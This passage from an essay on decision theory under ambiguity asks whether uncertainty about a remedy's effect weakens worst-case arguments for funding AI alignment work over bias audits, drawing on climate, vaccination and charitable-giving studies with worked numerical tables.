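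Cost is only a partial stand-in for effect. With a fixed budget, not knowing the price of a tonne of abatement is the same as not knowing how many tonnes the budget will buy, which is very close to not knowing e. But a planner with a fixed emissions target will still reach it if the price is high, only by spending more, whereas a safety measure that does not work does not reduce the danger. In the notation above, ambiguity about cost makes the value of acting vary by Δc regardless of the hazard, while ambiguity about effect makes it vary by pLΔe, which can be enormous if L is the loss of everything. The climate figures therefore support the direction of the result but cannot be used to estimate its size for AI.

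Two planners who are equally averse to ambiguity can still disagree about how much to do if their beliefs differ. Liu and colleagues found that optimal abatement can fall sharply, or to zero, if the decision-maker thinks other people have overstated climate change or its damage.

Private investors in clean technology face ambiguity mostly about the remedy, since they do not know what return a project will bring. *Ambiguity vs. Risk in Investment Decisions* (Flammer, Giroux and colleagues, 2025) shows that under fairly general conditions this ambiguity deters investment more than an equivalent known risk would. An investor would always accept some projects with known odds that they would reject with ambiguous ones, and never the reverse. An ambiguity-averse society could therefore want more abatement than an ambiguity-neutral one, while some of its companies are less willing to pay for it.

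Minimax regret, a different decision rule, also favours rapid cuts. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, built 100 versions of climate-economy models from published components, found the best policy for each, and tested every policy in all 100. The policy chosen by minimax regret brings net emissions to zero by 2050. The policy that does best on average, when all the models are weighted equally, reaches net zero nearly thirty years later.

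Minimax regret does not always favour prevention; with only two options and a symmetrical range, it gave the same answer as the midpoint. Rennels and colleagues get a different result because emitting too much carbon causes far more regret than emitting too little. Exceeding the optimum by about 500 billion tonnes of carbon causes about four times as much regret, on average, as falling short by the same amount, and the largest regret is about fifteen times as great. This imbalance comes mainly from uncertainty about climate damage and about future population, growth and emissions. The models also make different assumptions about the cost of abatement, but these do not create a comparable risk of cutting emissions too much.

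Their conclusion does not depend on considering only the worst case, because the recommended cuts were nearly the same until 2050 when they minimised average regret. This supports early action more strongly than a maxmin argument would, but it depends on the damage models, and the most alarming of these assume that warming keeps slowing economic growth for years afterwards.

### When the result weakens

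Treating a patient who may be ill makes illness less harmful but no less likely. Economists call this kind of precaution self-insurance, and they call precautions that lower the probability of harm self-protection. Sprinklers are self-insurance against fire, and safer wiring is self-protection. Most work against AI catastrophe is self-protection, so we can't use the diagnosis example to determine how ambiguity aversion affects that work.

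Snow (2011), in *Ambiguity aversion and the propensities for self-insurance and self-protection*, found that ambiguity aversion increases both self-insurance and self-protection. Alary, Gollier and Treich (2012), in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, found that it increases self-insurance but, under conditions they regard as natural, decreases self-protection. The results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about how much a precaution achieves when the danger is high.

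Suppose someone has 100, may lose 64 of it, and has utility equal to the square root of their wealth. The probability of the loss is either 10 or 30 per cent, with equal weight on each. Each of three available measures lowers the probability by 5 percentage points on average. The table gives the most this person would pay for each measure.

| What the measure does | Probability of loss afterwards | Worth paying, on average | Worth paying, under maxmin |
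|---|---|---|---|
| Removes a quarter of the risk | 7.5% or 22.5% | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| Removes 5 percentage points | 5% or 25% | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Removes all of a 10% risk and none of a 30% risk | 0% or 30% | 3.6 | 0 |

Snow assumes that a measure cuts the probability of harm by the same proportion however high that probability is, which is also what a constant e means. A measure that removes a quarter of the risk fits this assumption. Its absolute reduction is largest where the probability is highest, so it narrows the spread of possible probabilities, and ambiguity aversion makes it more valuable.

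A measure that removes 5 percentage points fits the assumption behind the main result of Alary and colleagues. The gap between the two probabilities is 20 points before and after, so the measure does not reduce the ambiguity. Its cost has a small effect in the other direction. A pessimist thinks the loss is likely, and someone who has just lost 64 would miss the money spent on precautions more than someone who still has 100. This lowers the price from 3.6 to 3.4.

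Alary and colleagues also found that ambiguity aversion discourages precautions even more when they spread the possible probabilities further apart. The measure that works only if the risk is 10 per cent is an extreme case. A maxmin chooser assumes the risk is 30 per cent, so the measure is worthless to them.

How a remedy's effect varies with the hazard therefore matters as much as whether the hazard is ambiguous. In Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, the same success in alignment research lowered the hazard by a similar number of percentage points at every level of hazard, so ambiguity about the hazard would add little to the case for that research. It would add much more to the case for a pause that halved the hazard, however high it was.

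When people take the precaution also matters. In the model of Alary and colleagues, they pay for it in the same period as any loss occurs. Berger (2014), in *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention*, assumed that they make the effort one period earlier, and derived what he considers simple and plausible conditions under which ambiguity aversion increases both self-protection and insurance. His assumption fits safety research and regulation better, because they would have to come before the catastrophe they are meant to prevent.

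The argument from cost reverses when the hazard is extinction. Nobody would be left to miss the money, so a pessimist should regard spending as cheaper, if anything. Suppose the catastrophe in the example destroys everything, so that utility is zero however much was spent beforehand. The measure that removes 5 percentage points of risk is then worth 11.4 on average and 12.9 under maxmin. But a measure that works only when the danger is low is still worthless to a maxmin chooser.

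Vaccination is another kind of self-protection, and it also has side effects. In *On the effect of uncertainty on personal vaccination decisions*, Courbage and Peter (2021) used alpha-maxmin to analyse a vaccine that lowers the probability of sickness by a fixed number of percentage points. They found that ambiguity about either the vaccine's efficacy or the probability of side effects always makes ambiguity-averse people less willing to be vaccinated.

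Ambiguity about the probability of catching the disease could encourage or discourage vaccination. Some people would find side effects harder to bear if they were also sick. For them, vaccination widens the gap between being sick and being well, so ambiguity about the disease discourages them from vaccinating. Others would rather have the side effects and the illness together, and the same ambiguity encourages them to vaccinate. Courbage and Peter conclude that better information about a vaccine will always encourage vaccination, while better information about the disease may discourage some people.

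These models suggest that doubt about a remedy discourages its use more reliably than doubt about the hazard encourages it. The encouraging effect depends on the remedy doing enough extra good when the hazard is high, which it may not do.

### Whether people choose this way

Experiments only partly support the theory as a description of how people behave. In *The Effect of Ambiguity on Risk Management Choices* (2015), participants who could not buy insurance spent more on precautions when they knew the probability of a loss than when it was ambiguous. This agrees better with Alary and colleagues than with Snow. When insurance was available, ambiguous increases in the probability of loss made participants more likely to buy it.

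*Reluctance to Vaccinate* (Ritov and Baron, 1990) compared doubt about a disease with doubt about a vaccine. Participants imagined deciding whether to vaccinate a child against a flu that kills 10 in 10,000. The vaccine prevents the flu but can itself kill. According to *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994), participants should have accepted a vaccine that killed up to 9 in 10,000, but most set their limit well below that. Among these reluctant participants, the average limit was about 5 in 10,000, and some would accept no risk from the vaccine.

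Some participants also learned that there was a "risk group" of children whom the vaccine might kill. The overall death rate was the same as before, and no test could show whether their own child belonged to the group. This made people more reluctant to vaccinate. A similar risk group for death from the flu made no difference.

So doubt about the remedy made participants less willing to vaccinate, as the theory predicts, but doubt about the hazard did not make them more willing. Hearing about the flu's risk group should have made a parent who applied maxmin to their own child's chances more willing to vaccinate, because the vaccine in the story prevented the flu completely, removing any doubt about whether the child was susceptible to it.

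Ritov and Baron favour a rival explanation for the basic reluctance: omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm allowed by doing nothing. This bias can explain why people demand a much safer vaccine even when they know all the probabilities. It shrank considerably when participants heard that the children killed by the vaccine would have died of the flu anyway. The extra effect of the risk group is harder to explain by omission bias, since the act and the death rate were unchanged. Ritov and Baron attribute that effect to ambiguity, meaning missing information that one would want before acting. They consider the reaction a mistake in this case because nobody could obtain the information.

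Both biases make people less willing to choose the remedy here, so the experiment cannot show how strong ambiguity aversion would be on its own. The same problem would arise in studying people's views on any AI policy that involves acting and might cause harm, such as a pause that delays medical research.

O'Rourke Stuart, Windschitl and colleagues (2022), in *Attributions for ambiguity in a treatment-decision context can create ambiguity aversion or seeking*, removed the difference between acting and not acting by having participants choose between two treatments for an imagined severe skin rash. One cream worked 75 per cent of the time, and the other somewhere between 60 and 90 per cent of the time. The researchers varied the reason for the range.

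In their opening study, some participants read that the range came from clinical trials with different results, and others read that it came from shipments whose active ingredient had weakened at different rates. According to a 2022 summary on the blog BE Outlines, nearly two thirds of the 492 participants chose the 75 per cent cream, whichever explanation they had read. They also thought the cream with the range was less likely to work, even though the midpoint of its range was 75 per cent.

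In their next study, with 271 students, they attributed the range to the patient's overall health. The aversion disappeared on average, and students who rated their own health highly tended to pick the range. In a further study of 242 people, participants clearly preferred the range when success depended on how regularly they applied the cream or how strong their immune system was, but had no preference when it depended on their genes. O'Rourke Stuart suggests that people's knowledge and control matter, because patients can decide to apply a cream regularly but can't choose their genes.

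These participants probably favoured the cream because they expected to be in the upper part of the range, where its success rate was above 75 per cent, and not because they enjoyed ambiguity. In the smooth model, they put more weight on the higher success rates, and their φ may have been as concave as anyone else's. People who would carry out a remedy themselves might be overconfident in the same way, while outsiders who see only conflicting studies of it would prefer something with a known success rate.

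## Can doubt about the remedy reverse the worst-case argument?

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) uses the worst-case argument to defend laws regulating advanced AI. He argues that a serious risk of catastrophe with no firm probability is a good reason to follow maxmin. He is replying to writers who think policymakers should disregard catastrophic AI risks because nobody can quantify them. As evidence of the hazard, he cites a survey of AI experts and the many species that humans and invasive animals have driven to extinction. But his argument justifies regulation only if regulation reduces the risk, and he does not estimate how much it would.

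An example, with illustrative numbers rather than estimates, shows how much depends on that condition. A catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units (L), and a documented harm, such as biased hiring, causes a loss of 10 units (H). The hazard p is between 0.1 and 10 per cent. A funder can spend its budget on either alignment work or bias audits. Alignment work removes a proportion e of the hazard, and audits remove 10 per cent of the documented harm, or 1 unit.

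| Option | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,000p + 10 |
| Alignment work | 1,000p(1 − e) + 10 |
| Audits | 1,000p + 9 |

Because these are losses, a maxmin funder picks the option whose highest expected loss is lowest.

### When the effect is known

Suppose everyone agrees that alignment work removes 2 per cent of the hazard.

| Option | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 11 | 20 | 110 |
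| Alignment work | 10.98 | 19.8 | 108 |
| Audits | 10 | 19 | 109 |

A funder whose best estimate of the hazard is 1 per cent picks audits, which have a loss of 19, against 19.8 for alignment work. A maxmin funder uses the last column and picks alignment work, as supporters of the worst-case argument intend, because its loss is 108, against 109 for audits. The two options are equally good at a hazard of 5 per cent, so the choice depends on whether the funder acts on a higher or lower figure.

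Even so, alignment work does not make the worst case much better. Cass Sunstein's *‘We simply do not know’* discusses the philosopher John Rawls's defence of worst-case reasoning. Rawls thought such reasoning suited situations where probabilities are unknown, where people care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and where the alternatives could turn out unacceptably badly. Stephen Gardiner illustrated the idea with two gambles, one that brings either $100 or being shot and another that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Choosing the second removes the risk of being shot.

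Alignment work in the example offers no such safety. If the hazard is 10 per cent, funding this work lowers it only to 9.8 per cent, so Rawls's defence hardly applies. The older rule that ignores probabilities and compares only the worst outcomes would even favour audits, because a catastrophe could happen either way, and the total loss would then be 1,009 with audits and 1,010 without them.

Sunstein also worries that someone who spends heavily against every catastrophe of unknown probability may have nothing left for very bad harms that are 90 per cent likely. Likewise, if the example included ten separate catastrophes of this kind, each with a remedy that removes 2 per cent of its hazard, a maxmin funder would pay for all ten remedies before any audits.

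That objection assumes the remedies work. Nobody could know that e is exactly 2 per cent. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions and limited data. A precise e for alignment research would be a good example.

### When the remedy might do nothing

Suppose that e could be anything from 0 to 4 per cent, whatever the hazard is. The midpoint is still 2 per cent, but the worst case for alignment work becomes a hazard of 10 per cent and no effect, which gives a loss of 110. The worst-case loss for audits is still 109, so a maxmin funder now picks audits.

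The general condition follows from writing out both worst cases. For alignment work the highest loss is p_max(1 − e_min)L + H, and for audits it is p_max L + (1 − a_min)H, where a is the proportion of the documented harm that audits remove. After cancelling the terms they share, alignment work wins if

p_max · e_min · L > a_min · H.

With the numbers above, this means e_min has to be more than 1 per cent. The condition does not depend on the best estimate of the hazard or on the most that alignment work could achieve. A maxmin funder would therefore change their decision if a study raised e_min from 0 to 1.5 per cent, but not if it raised e_max from 4 to 40 per cent.

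A higher p_max or a larger loss makes the condition easier to meet, as long as e_min is positive. If p_max were 50 per cent, an e_min above 0.2 per cent would be enough. If the loss from a catastrophe were a million units, the threshold would be 0.001 per cent. But if e_min is zero, the left-hand side is zero however large the other numbers are. A maxmin funder who thinks alignment research might achieve nothing will therefore not be persuaded to fund it by the enormous number of future lives at stake.

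Jones found something similar without using maxmin. When he raised the maximum hazard from 2 to 10 per cent, the share of his simulations in which spending nothing was best fell from 33.1 to 12.8 per cent. A higher hazard can justify spending on a weak remedy, as long as the remedy has some effect.

Alpha-maxmin, a less pessimistic rule, also favours audits, because it uses only the highest and lowest possible losses. The lowest loss with alignment work is 10.96, when the hazard is 0.1 per cent and e is 4 per cent, and the lowest with audits is 10. Audits also have the lower highest loss, so alpha-maxmin favours them for every value of α. (With e fixed at 2 per cent, it favoured alignment work whenever α was above about 0.49.) Alignment work saves the most when the hazard is 10 per cent and e is 4 per cent, but alpha-maxmin does not count that case because the loss is then 106, which is neither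 the highest nor the lowest for alignment work.

The smooth model includes it. Suppose the funder gives equal weight to the four combinations of the highest and lowest p with the highest and lowest e, and uses the exponential φ from the earlier examples. For each option, the table gives the certain loss that the funder would consider equally bad.

| Ambiguity aversion | Alignment work | Audits |
|---|---|---|
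| None | 59.49 | 59.50 |
| Moderate (k = 0.1) | 101.3 | 102.1 |
| Strong (k = 1) | 108.6 | 108.3 |

A funder with no aversion to ambiguity is almost indifferent between alignment work and audits. Moderate aversion favours alignment work, because the funder gives more weight to the high hazard, where alignment work saves either 4 units or nothing and audits save 1. The funder prefers audits only when k is above about 0.61. Doubt about the remedy can therefore reverse the worst-case argument, but in this model only if the funder concentrates almost entirely on the single worst combination.

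### When the remedy might backfire

If e could be as low as −1 per cent, alignment work might raise a hazard of 10 per cent to 10.1 per cent. Its worst case is then 111, compared with 110 for doing nothing, so a maxmin funder would rather leave the money unspent than pay for the research. Raising the top of the hazard range makes the research look worse still:

| Highest possible hazard | Do nothing | Alignment work | Audits |
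|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 110 | 111 | 109 |
| 20% | 210 | 212 | 209 |
| 50% | 510 | 515 | 509 |

Greater ambiguity about the hazard magnifies a remedy's worst-case effect, whether good or bad. If alignment work were sure to remove at least 2 per cent of the hazard, raising p_max from 10 to 50 per cent would increase its worst-case saving from 2 units to 10. If the work might instead add 1 per cent to the hazard, the same change would increase its worst-case damage from 1 unit to 5. A campaigner who persuades a maxmin funder that the hazard could be 50 per cent, but not that the remedy is safe, therefore weakens the case for that remedy.

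A maxmin funder may gain nothing from more research. In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023) study a policymaker who must either adopt a new policy or keep the status quo. The data are noisy, and even an unlimited amount of them might not show which option is better. The policymaker decides in advance how to respond to each possible result. They prove that, under one condition, keeping the status quo regardless of the data is optimal under maxmin.

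The condition is that the status quo can do worst in a situation where the new policy would not help. The example meets this condition because doing nothing does worst when the hazard is 10 per cent, and alignment work might then be useless or harmful. A maxmin funder choosing between that work and doing nothing could therefore decide now to ignore every future study of it, however encouraging. Montiel Olea and colleagues call the maxmin rule "ultra-pessimistic".

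A funder could avoid this by waiting for the studies and then narrowing the range of e. If the studies convinced the funder that e was at least 1.5 per cent, maxmin would recommend alignment work again. But noisy data never strictly exclude a value, so someone has to decide when a harmful effect is too implausible to consider. Maxmin does not specify when that is, although the decision about funding can depend on it.

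### When the audits might fail too

So far we have assumed that audits would certainly remove a tenth of the documented harm. Suppose instead that they remove between 0 and 20 per cent of it, and that e is again between 0 and 4 per cent. Either remedy might now achieve nothing, so alignment work, audits and doing nothing all have a worst case of 110, and maxmin ranks them equally.

Audits weakly dominate doing nothing, meaning that they are never worse here and are sometimes better. According to *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, researchers almost all agree that people should discard dominated options before applying any other rule, which rules out doing nothing. Dominance doesn't settle the choice between alignment work and audits, since each is better than the other in some cases.

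The tie means that effect ambiguity does not favour present harms as such. Under maxmin, it favours whichever remedy is certain to achieve something, and even a very small guaranteed effect would break the tie. If audits were sure to remove at least 0.1 per cent of the documented harm, they would win by 0.01 units. Alignment work would match them if it were sure to remove at least 0.01 per cent of the hazard. It seems odd to let such small differences decide where the whole budget goes.

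A funder might do better by dividing the budget between remedies. Manski (2025) notes in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* that the maxmin choice between two treatments depends on which combinations of results are possible. Suppose that, at a hazard of 10 per cent, exactly one of the two remedies works and saves 1 unit, but nobody knows which. If half the money achieves half as much, splitting it equally is sure to save half a unit, whereas spending it all on one remedy might save nothing. Tossing a coin to choose a colour for the unknown urn works for the same reason.

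If both remedies can fail together, splitting the budget does not improve the worst case. Joint failure seems more likely for AI, because companies might ignore the results of both alignment work and audits.

### When the effect depends on the hazard

In the calculations above, any value of e could occur with any value of p. Without that assumption, the answer can change even if the ranges of p and e stay the same. Suppose again that audits are certain to save 1 unit, but that only two combinations of p and e are possible.

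| How hazard and effect are related | Loss with alignment work, p = 0.1% | Loss with alignment work, p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Works best when the hazard is high (e = 0, then 4%) | 11 | 106 |
| Works best when the hazard is low (e = 4%, then 0) | 10.96 | 110 |

Audits have a worst case of 109 in both rows, so alignment work beats them if it works best when the hazard is high and loses to them if it works best when the hazard is low. In the first row, doing nothing has its worst outcome in a situation where alignment work helps, so the condition that let a maxmin funder ignore all the data no longer holds.

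A funder who has no idea how the size of the hazard and the effectiveness of the remedy are related has to allow for every combination, including a high hazard with a useless remedy. The worst case is then 110 again, so audits have the better worst case.

It is hard to say which relationship is more realistic for AI. Research might remove a smaller share of a high hazard than of a low one, as it did in the scenarios based on Growiec and Prettner, because an AI system that is hard to align in one way may be hard to align in others. But the hazard might be high mainly because developers neglect cheap precautions, in which case work on those precautions could remove much of it. If developers already take them, the hazard is lower and further work may add little. Jones drew the hazard and the effectiveness of spending independently in his simulations, which is reasonable without data but still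 assumes that the two are unrelated.

Applying maxmin requires little of this information. Alignment work beats audits as long as the remaining hazard is always below 9.9 per cent, because the loss is then below 109. The work must therefore lower a hazard that starts at 10 per cent to below 9.9 per cent, but it could have no effect on a hazard that starts below 9.9 per cent.

A maxmin funder can favour alignment work even when it might be very harmful. Suppose the first row of the table included a third possibility, in which the hazard is 5 per cent and alignment work raises it to 9.5 per cent. The loss would then be 105 with alignment work and 59 with audits. The funder would still choose alignment work, because its highest loss is 106 and the highest loss with audits is 109. This is a serious objection to the maxmin rule, which compares the two options' worst cases, even when these happen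 in different circumstances, and ignores everything else.

### Minimax regret

Minimax regret compares the options within the same circumstances. The 2025 review *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* describes both rules as ways for climate economists to find policies that are not too sensitive to mistaken assumptions. It mentions a study by Cai and Sanstad that applied minimax regret to uncertainty about technical change in reducing emissions from energy, which is largely doubt about a remedy.

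Manski explains that the two rules agree only in special cases, particularly when the best achievable result is the same in every possible situation. In the example, the lowest achievable loss varies from 10 to 109, mostly because of a hazard that the funder can barely change. Regret subtracts that part and leaves only the loss that a different choice would have avoided. (The comparison is with the best available option, so it is not the same as asking how much difference the funder makes compared with doing nothing.)

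Suppose e is between 0 and 4 per cent and audits are sure to save 1 unit. If alignment work achieves nothing, a funder who chose it loses 1 unit more than with audits. If the hazard is 10 per cent and alignment work would remove 4 per cent of it, a funder who chose audits loses 109 instead of 106, a regret of 3. The largest regret is 1 for alignment work and 3 for audits, so minimax regret recommends alignment work, although maxmin recommended audits on the same information.

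The answer changes only if alignment work might do a fair amount of harm:

| Lowest possible e | Largest regret, alignment work | Largest regret, audits | Share for alignment work if the budget is divisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| −1% | 2 | 3 | 60% |
| −2% | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| −3% | 4 | 3 | 43% |

When e_min is −1 per cent, minimax regret still favours alignment work, while maxmin ranks it below doing nothing. The rules disagree until e_min falls below −2 per cent, where both favour audits. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) gives the general condition for an all-or-nothing choice: a treatment wins under minimax regret if the upper and lower limits on its advantage add to more than zero. When e_min is 0, alignment work is between 1 unit worse than audits and 3 units better. At −2 per cent, it is between 3 units worse and 3 units better, so the limits add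 to zero.

The last column uses a formula from Manski, which divides each option's largest possible advantage by the sum of both options' largest advantages to get its share. In the first row, this is 3/(3 + 1). With that split, the largest regret is 0.75, lower than with either option alone. A maxmin funder would give audits the whole budget in every row.

Manski favours minimax regret because a choice whose largest possible regret is small is close to the best one, whatever the truth is. He also points out that a planner who divides people between treatments can compare the results and adjust the shares later. That would work for audits, since employers' hiring decisions can be checked afterwards, but much less well for alignment research, because nobody can count prevented catastrophes.

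Minimax regret has its own weakness, because it depends heavily on the most optimistic estimate of the remedy. If alignment work could remove at most 1.5 per cent of the hazard, the largest regret for audits would be 0.5, and the funder would choose audits. If the funder could not rule out an e of 50 per cent, the largest regret for audits would be 49, and the funder would choose alignment work unless it might increase the hazard by more than 48 per cent. An enthusiast whose claims nobody can disprove could therefore strongly influence a funder who minimises regret, just as a determined sceptic could influence one who follows maxmin.

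Rennels and colleagues checked their climate result by also minimising average regret, and the recommended cuts before 2050 hardly changed. The same check is less reassuring here. With equal weight on the four combinations of extreme values, average regret is nearly the same for alignment work (0.74) and audits (0.75). Alignment work does clearly better under minimax regret because of one combination, a hazard of 10 per cent and an e of 4 per cent.

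Minimax regret may not give a single answer once the funder has data. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that infinitely many decision rules minimize the maximum regret when the possible effects of a policy vary widely enough compared with the noise in the data. Some of these rules lead to quite different policies from the same data.

Better evidence about the remedy could make maxmin and minimax regret agree. If the funder knew that alignment work removed at least 1.5 per cent of the hazard, and could not rule out that it removed 4 per cent, both rules would recommend it, even if the hazard could still be anywhere between 0.1 and 10 per cent.

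## Ambiguity about the world and ambiguity about one's own contribution

The maxmin funder compared alignment work with audits by the total expected loss that would remain, most of which they could not affect. Many donors instead consider the difference they make, or how much better things go than if they had done nothing. For a donor with a single probability for each outcome, both measures rank the options the same way, because switching to the second subtracts the same figure, the value of doing nothing, from every option. With a range of probabilities, that figure varies across the range, and an ambiguity-averse donor can reach opposite decisions depending on the measure.

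### Greaves and MacAskill's reply

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their impact on the far future, roughly a century or more from now. They consider the objection that an ambiguity-averse donor should fund malaria bednets because the evidence for them is much better than the evidence for work on extinction risk or AI safety.

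Greaves and MacAskill answer that this objection is about ambiguity in the donor's own contribution. They think that if altruists mind ambiguity at all, they should mind ambiguity about how the world goes. That ambiguity is already considerable, since the estimates of extinction risk they cite range from about 1 to 50 per cent. They see no reason to expect that funding pandemic preparedness, for example, would add to it.

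They illustrate the distinction with Ellsberg's urns. Suppose someone already stands to win $100 if a ball from the unknown urn is red. They can now add a $100 bet on black, using either the 50–50 urn or the unknown one. If each prize adds 100 to utility and the unknown urn is between 40 and 60 per cent red, the expected utilities are:

| Where they bet on black | Total if 40% red | Total if 60% red | Added by the new bet |
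|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 urn | 90 | 110 | 50 |
| Unknown urn | 100 | 100 | 60 or 40 |

On its own, the bet on the unknown urn is ambiguous, but it cancels the ambiguity of the bet the person already has. A maxmin bettor who cares about the total therefore chooses it, because it guarantees a total of 100, while the worst-case expected total with the 50–50 urn is 90. A maxmin bettor who cares only about what the new bet adds chooses the 50–50 urn, because its expected payoff is 50 and the unknown urn's could be as low as 40.

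Greaves and colleagues give a political version. Catalina will be able to improve her country after an election in proportion to how well she knows the winning party, but she has to make friends in the parties before the vote. If she dislikes ambiguity about her own contribution, she will befriend both parties so that she can do the same amount of good whoever wins. If she dislikes ambiguity about the country's future, she will tend to concentrate on the party that would otherwise govern worse.

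Preventing a catastrophe is like the bet on black if it achieves most when the hazard is high. Greaves and MacAskill don't need the comparison to hold, because they are only answering an objection, and their answer works as long as prevention doesn't make the world more ambiguous.

They also think ambiguity aversion is irrational, though they acknowledge that some philosophers defend it. If they are right, the objection fails, but so does the worst-case argument for prevention. Their own case for prevention is unaffected because it relies on expected value.

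### A sure benefit against existential insurance

Lara Buchak's *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* (2023) compares two kinds of programme. A "steady increase program", such as handing out bednets, is sure to do a small amount of good. "Existential insurance", such as a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, slightly lowers the probability of something terrible. In Buchak's example, the terrible event has a utility of −100 and ordinary life has a utility of 0. The steady programme adds 1 to expected utility, and so does the insurance, which lowers the probability of the terrible event by 0.01. Someone who maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between them.

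Buchak then considers risk-avoidant people, who give extra weight to worse outcomes even when they know every probability. They prefer the insurance because all of its benefit comes in the cases that would otherwise go worst.

Ambiguity aversion has the opposite effect. Suppose the donor knows only that the insurance lowers the probability by 0.01 plus or minus s, so that it is worth between 1 − 100s and 1 + 100s. Alpha-maxmin then values it at

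1 − (2α − 1) × 100s,

which is less than 1 whenever α is above one half. If s is 0.005, the insurance is worth 0.75 to a donor with an α of 0.75 and 0.5 to a maxmin donor. Both prefer the steady programme.

A donor can be both risk-avoidant and ambiguity-averse, in which case the choice depends on which attitude is stronger. Suppose the terrible event has a probability of 10 per cent, and the donor squares the 0.9 probability of avoiding it, treating it as 0.81. For this donor, the steady programme is worth 0.9, and insurance that certainly removes one percentage point of the risk is worth 1.81. Even under maxmin, they would choose the insurance if it was sure to remove at least half a percentage point.

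Buchak adds a third kind of programme, the "existential lottery", which slightly raises the probability of something wonderful, such as settling other planets. Risk-avoidant people like this least and risk-seeking people like it most. Neither group ranks the steady programme first when all three have the same expected utility. Only ambiguity aversion can rank it first. This is surprising because people often defend bednets as the choice that avoids risk, though they may mean the risk that their own donation achieves nothing.

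### When the insurance offsets existing ambiguity

In Buchak's comparison, the donor knows how likely the terrible event is without the insurance, so all the ambiguity is about the insurance's effect. When she discusses how donors should divide their money, she points out that ambiguity-averse people can find a charity more attractive if it hedges against ambiguity already in the world.

We can add this to her model by supposing the hazard is either 5 or 15 per cent. The insurance still removes between 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so s is still 0.005, and the steady programme still adds 1.

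| Option | Expected utility at a 5% hazard | Expected utility at a 15% hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −5 | −15 |
| Steady programme | −4 | −14 |
| Insurance that removes a tenth of the hazard | −4.5 | −13.5 |
| Insurance that removes more when the hazard is low | −3.5 | −14.5 |

A maxmin donor who cares about the state of the world prefers insurance that removes a tenth of the hazard to the steady programme, because the insurance's worst case is −13.5 and the steady programme's is −14. Here the donor knows e exactly, and the insurance's effect ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 points only because p is unknown. If the insurance works better when the hazard is low, or if its effect is unrelated to the hazard, its worst case is −14.5 and the donor prefers the steady programme.

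So the donor has to know both that a programme will lower the risk by between 0.5 and 1.5 points and why the range is that wide. But a donor who cares about their own contribution can ignore the reason, since in every version the insurance might add only 0.5 and the steady programme is sure to add 1.

### Alignment work and audits again

In the earlier example, a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000 units, the hazard is between 0.1 and 10 per cent, and audits are sure to save 1 unit. Doing nothing leaves an expected loss between 11 and 110 units, a range of 99. Alignment work that certainly removes 2 per cent of the hazard lowers the expected loss to between 10.98 and 108 units, a range of 97.02. This work is weak insurance against a high hazard, but it reduces ambiguity about the world.

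If e could be anything from 0 to 4 per cent, whatever the hazard, the loss is between 10.96 and 110. That range is 99.04 units, so alignment work no longer narrows it. The increase is tiny, and a small guaranteed effect would remove it. In general, alignment work narrows the range if

e_min / e_max > p_min / p_max.

Here the right-hand side is one hundredth, so if e_max is 4 per cent, an e_min above 0.04 per cent is enough. Greaves and MacAskill therefore seem right that prevention need not add much ambiguity to the world. But a maxmin funder looks at the top of the range, not its width, so e_min must still be above 1 per cent for alignment work to beat audits.

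Now suppose the funder applies maxmin to their own contribution, which is 1,000pe for alignment work. The table compares the two measures. In the last two rows, e is again unrelated to p.

| What the funder knows | Highest loss: alignment work | Highest loss: audits | Smallest contribution: alignment work | Smallest contribution: audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p from 0.1% to 10%, e = 2% | 108 | 109 | 0.02 | 1 |
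| p = 10%, e from 0 to 4% | 110 | 109 | 0 | 1 |
| p from 0.1% to 10%, e from 0 to 4% | 110 | 109 | 0 | 1 |
| p from 0.1% to 10%, e from −1% to 4% | 111 | 109 | −1 | 1 |

In the first row, the funder knows exactly how effective alignment work is, but whether ambiguity about the hazard favours it still depends on the measure. Alignment work wins if the funder judges by the state of the world, because the worst case is then a high hazard. It loses by 0.02 to 1 if the funder judges by their own contribution, because the worst case is then a low hazard, which leaves little to prevent.

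This reversal doesn't require extreme pessimism. Under alpha-maxmin, a funder who evaluates the state of the world prefers alignment work if α is above about 0.49, but a funder who evaluates their own contribution prefers it only if α is below about 0.51. In the smooth model with k = 0.1 and equal weight on the two hazards, the state of the world after funding alignment work is equivalent to a sure loss of 101.1, compared with 102.1 after funding audits. But the funder values their contribution at 0.96 if they fund alignment work and at 1 if they fund audits.

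Effect ambiguity counts against alignment work on both measures. In the last three rows, audits win either way. For a maxmin funder concerned with their own contribution, p_min replaces p_max in the earlier condition for choosing alignment work, which becomes

p_min · e_min · L > a_min · H,

as long as e_min is not negative. If alignment work might do harm, it does the most harm at p_max, so the two conditions are the same. Greaves and MacAskill's distinction therefore matters to a maxmin funder only if the remedy is certain to do some good.

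When the hazard is ambiguous, a maxmin funder concerned with the state of the world acts on the highest estimate they cannot rule out, while one concerned with their own contribution acts on the lowest. If the hazard might be only 0.01 per cent, the upper limit of LeCun's estimate, the guaranteed contribution of alignment work falls from 0.02 to 0.002. Evidence that the hazard might be 50 per cent would not raise it, but larger stakes would. With the original range for the hazard and an e of 2 per cent, alignment work would be sure to contribute more than audits if a catastrophe caused a loss of more than 50,000 units.

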